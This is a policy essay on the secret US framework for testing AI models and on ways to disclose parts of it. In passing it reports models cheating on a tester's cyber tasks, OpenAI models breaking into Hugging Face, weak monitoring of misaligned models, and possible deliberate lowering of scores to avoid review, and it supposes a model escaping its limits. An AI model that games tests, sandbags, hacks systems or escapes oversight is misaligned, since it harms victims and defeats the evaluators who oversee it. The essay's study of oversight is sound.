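The largest gap is in whistleblower protection for employees of AI companies. An employee with a security clearance who sees misconduct during an NSA test can report it to the agency's inspector general. Federal law protects employees of intelligence contractors from retaliation, but a company that lends the NSA a model under a voluntary agreement may not count as a contractor. The broader whistleblower laws for federal contractors exclude most work for intelligence agencies, so they might not protect these employees either.

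California's SB 53 covers part of this gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. SB 53 could protect such an employee who reported that the company had secretly given CAISI a weaker model than the one it planned to sell, if doing so hid a catastrophic danger. But a state law can't authorise anyone to give classified information to a state official.

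In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI workers who report security vulnerabilities or lawbreaking to the government, Congress or their employers. It does not appear to have become law. Neither the bill nor any existing protection would let an employee give a reporter a classified test result. Doing so can be a crime even if the result shows serious misconduct, because American law has no general public interest defence for leaks.

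## Is the secrecy justified?

Secrecy is easy to justify for test tasks and working attacks but hard to justify for the rules of the review. It is less clear whether scores and decisions about individual models should be secret, because some details would help an attacker and others would mainly help the public judge the testers. Even prominent critics of the US review framework accept that the government should keep some of the testing secret, and they object mainly to it hiding how the programme works.

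### The administration's reasons

The administration has not published a full explanation for withholding the framework. In August the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, that defenders of the secrecy had cited national security and the "evolving nature" of the document. Bot Mutiny reported that the government, in its October letter to Protect Democracy, cited national security and the confidentiality of companies' customer lists.

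According to Gizmodo, The Wall Street Journal linked the pause in CAISI's public reports to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

National security is a serious reason for secrecy, but officials have not explained publicly why it applies to all seven pages of the framework. The claim that the document is still changing is a much weaker reason. Agencies often publish drafts and then revise them, as NIST is doing with its guide to measuring uplift. If the rules change often, developers need to see the current version even more. Semafor also reported that officials told companies in August that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, so they evidently thought they could discuss at least part of it openly.

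### What could publication give away?

There are four main arguments for secrecy, and none of them covers everything that the government can hide.

| Argument for secrecy | Rules | Test materials | Results | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details could help attackers | No | Yes | Only detailed ones, such as exploits | Rarely |
| Developers could train models for the test | No | Yes | Only if they reveal the tasks | No |
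| Thresholds show what the NSA can do and what it fears | Only the threshold | Yes | Sometimes, in combination | Sometimes, in combination |
| Companies would share less | No | Only what companies supplied | Yes, at least until they fix the problems | Only confidential details, such as customers' names |

An unrepaired flaw or a working exploit is dangerous in the wrong hands, so testers have a strong reason to hide any task that contains one. Publishing a detailed result can be just as risky. If the NSA announced that a model had found a way into a certain brand of industrial controller, attackers would know where to look even if the agency withheld the method.

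Publishing a model's plain score on hacking tests seems likely to help defenders at least as much as attackers, unless foreign spies use it to choose which unreleased model to steal. Before a model's release, most criminals can't use it, but a warning about its abilities could help hospitals and banks prepare. After the release, attackers can learn what the model can do by trying it.

Keeping scores secret also leaves many defenders uninformed. In evidence for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix quoted an article by Merve Hickok, who warned that many of the cybersecurity professionals who protect critical infrastructure will not know how the models score (*Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, 2026).

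Jake Taylor, whom Hendrix credits with establishing CAISI, would make even the tests public. According to Hendrix's summary, Taylor wants the government to build standardised public testing tools, and thinks the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs the risk of disclosure to adversaries. Public tests can be useful when they rely on flaws that already have patches, as ExploitBench does. But nobody can safely put a zero-day in a public test, so public tests can't fully replace secret ones.

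Secrecy also keeps a test accurate, because developers can't train a model on tasks they haven't seen. Training on known tasks usually inflates a score, but a developer could also use it to lower one. A model that passes the NSA's threshold may face up to 30 days of government review, which a developer in a hurry might want to avoid. There is no public evidence that any developer has lowered a score this way, but testers would find it harder to rule out if the tasks were public.

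This is probably the best argument for secrecy, because it applies even to a test with no dangerous content. But it justifies keeping only the tasks secret, and only while testers are still using them. Exam boards keep next year's questions secret but publish the syllabus and past papers. The NSA could likewise describe the skills it tests and publish old tasks that no longer contain live exploits. It could also publish how long a review lasts, since that would not help a model pass.

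The threshold is a harder case, because it is both a rule and a clue to what the NSA knows. Suppose the NSA counted a model as covered only if it could get past a certain type of intrusion alarm. A foreign government would learn from the published threshold that the NSA considers that alarm hard to beat and worries about models that can do it. A bare number, such as 15 tasks out of 20, would reveal much less, but neither a foreign government nor the public could do much with it without seeing the tasks.

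The government could therefore keep the exact threshold secret but describe it in general terms, for example as the ability to take over a small company's network without human help. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued that officials have no justification for hiding "relatively safe information", such as the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating it. This goes a little too far, since some of the criteria might reveal secret methods.

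But Londoño's argument is persuasive for the framework's reported definition of a covered model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. If that account is right, publishing the definition would reveal nothing about the NSA's abilities.

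Companies want confidentiality because a leak could help a competitor or a hacker. Before a release, they may give testers an unprotected model, a list of its weaknesses and internal documents. Because testing is voluntary, a company that feared leaks could hold back its most sensitive material. This is a good reason to protect what companies supply, but not to hide rules that the government wrote.

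Companies might even share more if they could read the rules for protecting their models. According to Axios, the framework limits which employees can access a model during the review, and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. A start-up that had never dealt with the NSA would probably find these protections reassuring.

Companies also seem to tolerate more publicity than this argument assumes. Senator Budd pointed out in his June letter that leading labs consistently work with outside benchmarking groups and argued that open findings help the whole field. In Britain, OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra even though AISI publishes unflattering results. However, AISI chooses what to publish, so it may have withheld the most damaging findings to stay on good terms with the companies.

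### The case for disclosure

On September 9, 2026, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the signers included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and consumer groups such as Public Citizen. These groups often disagree about how much the government should regulate business, so their letter is hard to dismiss as partisan.

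The coalition conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. It asked for the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", which are mostly rules, although "operational details" could include some things that testers should hide. The coalition also argued that Congress needs the framework while it considers its own AI laws. Lawmakers can't sensibly decide whether to copy or replace a system without knowing how it works.

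Testers' mistakes are one reason to want more disclosure. Overrating a model's hacking ability may delay a useful product, and underrating it may leave hospitals unprepared for attacks. AISI published its discovery that models were cheating on its cyber tasks, which let other testers look for the same problem. Outsiders can't help the NSA find flaws in its own benchmark, and they may never hear about any it finds.

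In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks warned that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and "group think" even among well-meaning officials. Staff with security clearances at other agencies can catch some mistakes, but they may share the NSA's assumptions. To help catch mistakes, outsiders would need a description of the test methods and reasonably detailed results, but not live exploits.

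The article summarises Deeks's 2025 book of the same name, whose title refers to two kinds of opacity. Classification hides how officials make national security decisions, and AI's complexity can prevent even those officials from understanding why a system recommended something. Deeks was writing mainly about agencies that use AI, for example to find possible targets in drone video. Testing can make AI less opaque by showing what a model does.

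But her argument also applies to a classified score. A senator with a clearance who learns that a model scored below the NSA's threshold still needs to know how many attempts it had, what tools it used and whether its safeguards were on. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) questioned whether members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate technical information about AI even if they receive it.

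Londoño made the broader claim that secret testing defeats its own purpose, because an evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a lab's safety claims and can't do that if the public can't read it. He also asked whether a lab could still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had approved its model. Secret tests don't reassure the public, but the government also tests models to warn its own agencies and help protect critical systems, and it can do some of that in secret.

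Secret rules are also hard to follow. Chris McGuire's complaint about "secret, voluntary rules", which Forlini reported in August, is especially strong here because a voluntary system works only if companies choose to take part, and they can't make a sensible choice about rules they haven't read. Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefings might stay out of the reviews for this reason. A start-up might not know, for example, that officials had encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release. It could submit too early a version or announce a launch date that left no time for a review.

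Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9, reports that officials did not let the invited companies scan or photograph the framework at the August meeting, so even they were relying largely on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Sources also told Axios that they still didn't know how to engage the government or who would review their models.

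Perhaps few companies need to see the rules today, since Axios's sources expected many developers of less advanced systems to fall outside them. But a company can't tell whether it is covered without a clear definition, and the definition may change. Mitchell reported that officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. The government could solve this problem by publishing the rules without releasing any tasks or scores.

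The rules may also favour the companies that saw them early. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios, while officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Stan (2026) highlighted this imbalance in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, made a similar complaint from the right.

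Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had also feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, which could secure the two companies' lead. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on these fears.

It isn't clear who benefits overall. The leading labs build the models under review, so officials had good reason to consult them, and a smaller company may gain if a larger rival has to wait 30 days. But outsiders can't read the rules, so they can't judge whether the rules favour the companies that commented on them. The government could answer much of this criticism by publishing the framework, the companies' proposed edits and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, even if it kept the partners' names confidential.

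Secrecy also keeps the public from knowing whether officials are acting out of caution or favouritism. When the Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 in June, it let about 100 organisations use the model, according to Hendrix's declaration. Each may have had an urgent security need, or some may have had good political connections. Hendrix did not allege favouritism, but he told the court that journalists could not determine whether it had occurred.

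This uncertainty also hurts honest officials, who can't show that they were fair. Londoño pointed out that people may suspect political motives whether the government approves a model or restricts it. They can't judge whether those suspicions are right without knowing the decision and the reason for it. A full explanation might reveal the danger that prompted a restriction, but officials could publish a general reason and let an inspector general check the details.

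### Does secrecy reduce public trust?

The coalition warned that withholding the framework would probably lead to a "loss of public trust". Many Americans already had little trust. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

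These answers suggest that a private assurance from the NSA or a lab would not satisfy many people. But the survey can't show whether the secrecy reduced trust, because Pew asked about regulation and responsible development in general, not about testing, almost two years before the framework existed. Publication might not increase trust immediately, especially if the rules are as vague as Axios's sources described. Gold reported that polls show growing public support for AI safety guardrails, but people can want stricter rules without trusting the officials who would apply them.

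### When can citizens agree to a secret?

Some policies work only in secret, but voters can't judge a policy they don't know about. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* describes how the political theorist Dennis Thompson tried to resolve this problem in 1999. He argued that secrecy could be justified if it was necessary, or if it satisfied a principle he called "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Under this principle, the government can keep something secret if it discloses that it is doing so and the public can debate the choice. Thompson thought citizens might well consent to some policies that publicity would undermine, if they had the opportunity.

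The classified benchmark satisfies this principle fairly well. Trump announced in a public order that officials would create one, so citizens could debate whether that was wise without seeing the tasks. The framework does worse, because the order did not say that the framework would be secret. The framework is also supposed to contain the confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for reviews, so by withholding it, the government prevents the public from learning what else companies must keep secret.

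*Secret Law* (2018), a law journal article, lists "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law" as its first principle for reform. The principle makes sense for the framework because the framework sets the terms on which others must keep secrets, even though it may not strictly be law, since companies can decline to take part.

Officials who apply Thompson's idea of imagined consent can easily persuade themselves that the public would agree with them, so someone outside the agency needs to check whether a secret is necessary.

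That check is impossible if nobody outside knows that the secret exists. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls such a secret "deep", and calls a secret "shallow" if the public knows that officials are withholding something but not what it contains. Pozen adapted the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele and treated it as a matter of degree, depending on how many people know about the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

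The framework is a fairly shallow secret because the public knows its title, date and length, and Protect Democracy could sue for a copy. A private request to hold back a model would be a deep secret if neither the company nor the government mentioned it. Nobody could effectively request a record of it under FOIA, because requesters have to describe what they want. The encryption weaknesses found in 2026 were a deep secret from the public until shortly before the NSA's warning in December.

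Pozen did not rule out deep secrets. He found them less objectionable if officials had clear authority, faced a crisis, and had a narrow, uncontroversial aim. He also considered whether disclosure would do severe harm and whether officials acknowledged what they had done as soon as possible. Temporarily hiding the encryption weaknesses meets several of these conditions. The secret rejection of models that VandeHei reported would be harder to defend, because the executive order gives officials no power to reject a model and nobody has acknowledged doing so.

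He also argued that the group sharing a secret needs to be diverse, though not necessarily large. Staff from several agencies and companies have seen the framework, but most of them either help run the system or work for companies it may cover. A committee of Congress or an independent reviewer would add a different point of view.

### Publishing some of it

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell he thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide "how the program works".

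Bank regulation offers a partial model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* argued that outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation, and that the same principle applies to AI. US bank regulators publish their rules but keep the ratings from their regular examinations confidential. The Federal Reserve also tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession and publishes the results for each bank by name. For years it withheld the full details of its models, partly so banks could not adjust their holdings just to pass.

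Banks objected that they could not properly predict or challenge the results, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In 2025, the Fed proposed publishing its stress-test models. The comparison is limited because the details of a hacking test could help an attacker, while those of a bank test could not. But it shows that a regulator can publish rules and named results for years while keeping part of the test secret, and that even the tested companies may eventually demand more openness.

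The US process for deciding whether to disclose zero-days is less encouraging. Outsiders could spot gaps in its published charter, such as the exception for nondisclosure agreements, but they can't check how the government applies the criteria without figures on the flaws it keeps secret.

Pozen recommended that Congress require agencies to disclose what types of action they take, for what reasons, and under what procedures and legal authority. They could still withhold the details of individual cases. For AI testing, an annual report could list how many models the NSA had tested, how many it had designated as covered, and how often officials had asked a company to delay a release. The public would at least learn if officials were secretly rejecting models. Because there are so few leading labs, even a total might identify a company, but totals covering a longer period would reduce that risk.

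Redacted documents can reveal more than totals do. Patel pointed to the special court that approves some NSA surveillance. Congress required officials to review the court's most important opinions for declassification. The published versions are usually partly redacted, but they have shown the public how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the court's orders. The government had long kept these programmes secret, so this is good evidence that it can safely publish more than it first thinks. The NSA could release redacted versions of its decisions about covered models.

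Patel cautioned that agencies' explanations of how they use AI could turn out to be boilerplate. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying what a summary must contain, such as the reason for a restriction, its legal basis and what the company must do to end it.

Delayed release works well for test materials, because testers can safely publish most tasks once they have stopped using them and users have patched the flaws involved. It works badly for rules, which companies need before they submit a model. Delay also makes decisions harder to challenge. Hendrix argued that journalists can report meaningfully on each model release only before or as it happens. A short, fixed deadline would make it harder for officials to extend a delay just because disclosure was inconvenient.

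### Outside reviewers

People with security clearances could check evidence that the public can't see. According to Patel, Deeks suggested an independent expert board, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Its members could examine the NSA's tasks and scores, then report publicly on whether the threshold was reasonable and whether the NSA had applied it consistently. The existing board's reports on surveillance suggest that this can work, but a new board would need stronger protection against dismissals like those that left the existing one without a quorum.

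Deeks also thought that foreign allies could act as a check on secret American programmes. AISI already does this to some extent, because it tests many of the same models and publishes some of its results. Deeks suggested that technology companies could restrain national security agencies too, but Patel thought this unlikely because the companies are eager for those agencies to use AI.

AI companies began giving outside evaluators much closer access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information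 and ask for a delay.

METR's reports from that autumn show that a redacted review can still inform the public. In an October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's misaligned models was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR added that some unpublished examples had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers couldn't see the examples, but learned that they existed and were unfavourable.

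A second report, in November, was harder to check. METR estimated how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers got METR's conclusion and knew that evidence was missing, but had to trust METR's judgment of what they couldn't see. No similar arrangement appears to exist for the NSA's benchmark. Such an arrangement would require evaluators with clearances and a rule that lets them publish their disagreements with the agency.

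### Public reports on the Hugging Face breach

Companies have also described serious cyber failures in public. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face published its own analysis of the attack on August 4, the day officials showed companies the framework. It counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models from July 9 to 13, according to Mitchell. Hours after the White House meeting, OpenAI reported two more security breaches, Semafor wrote.

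The public learned whose models had attacked Hugging Face, when, and on what scale. AISI was similarly open about its own testing failure that summer. These disclosures are strong evidence that not every serious failure is too dangerous to describe, though they don't show that publishing every technical detail would be safe.

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to report the breach because it was the victim and could examine the attack on its own systems. The public therefore did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account. If a model escaped its limits inside a classified test but attacked nobody outside, there would be no victim to publish a second account.

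Axios's sources said in September that the final version of the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. When Axios asked about the framework that month, a White House official said only that the administration was still working with industry on how to implement it. In late July, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups had asked the administration to open an independent investigation into the Hugging Face breach.
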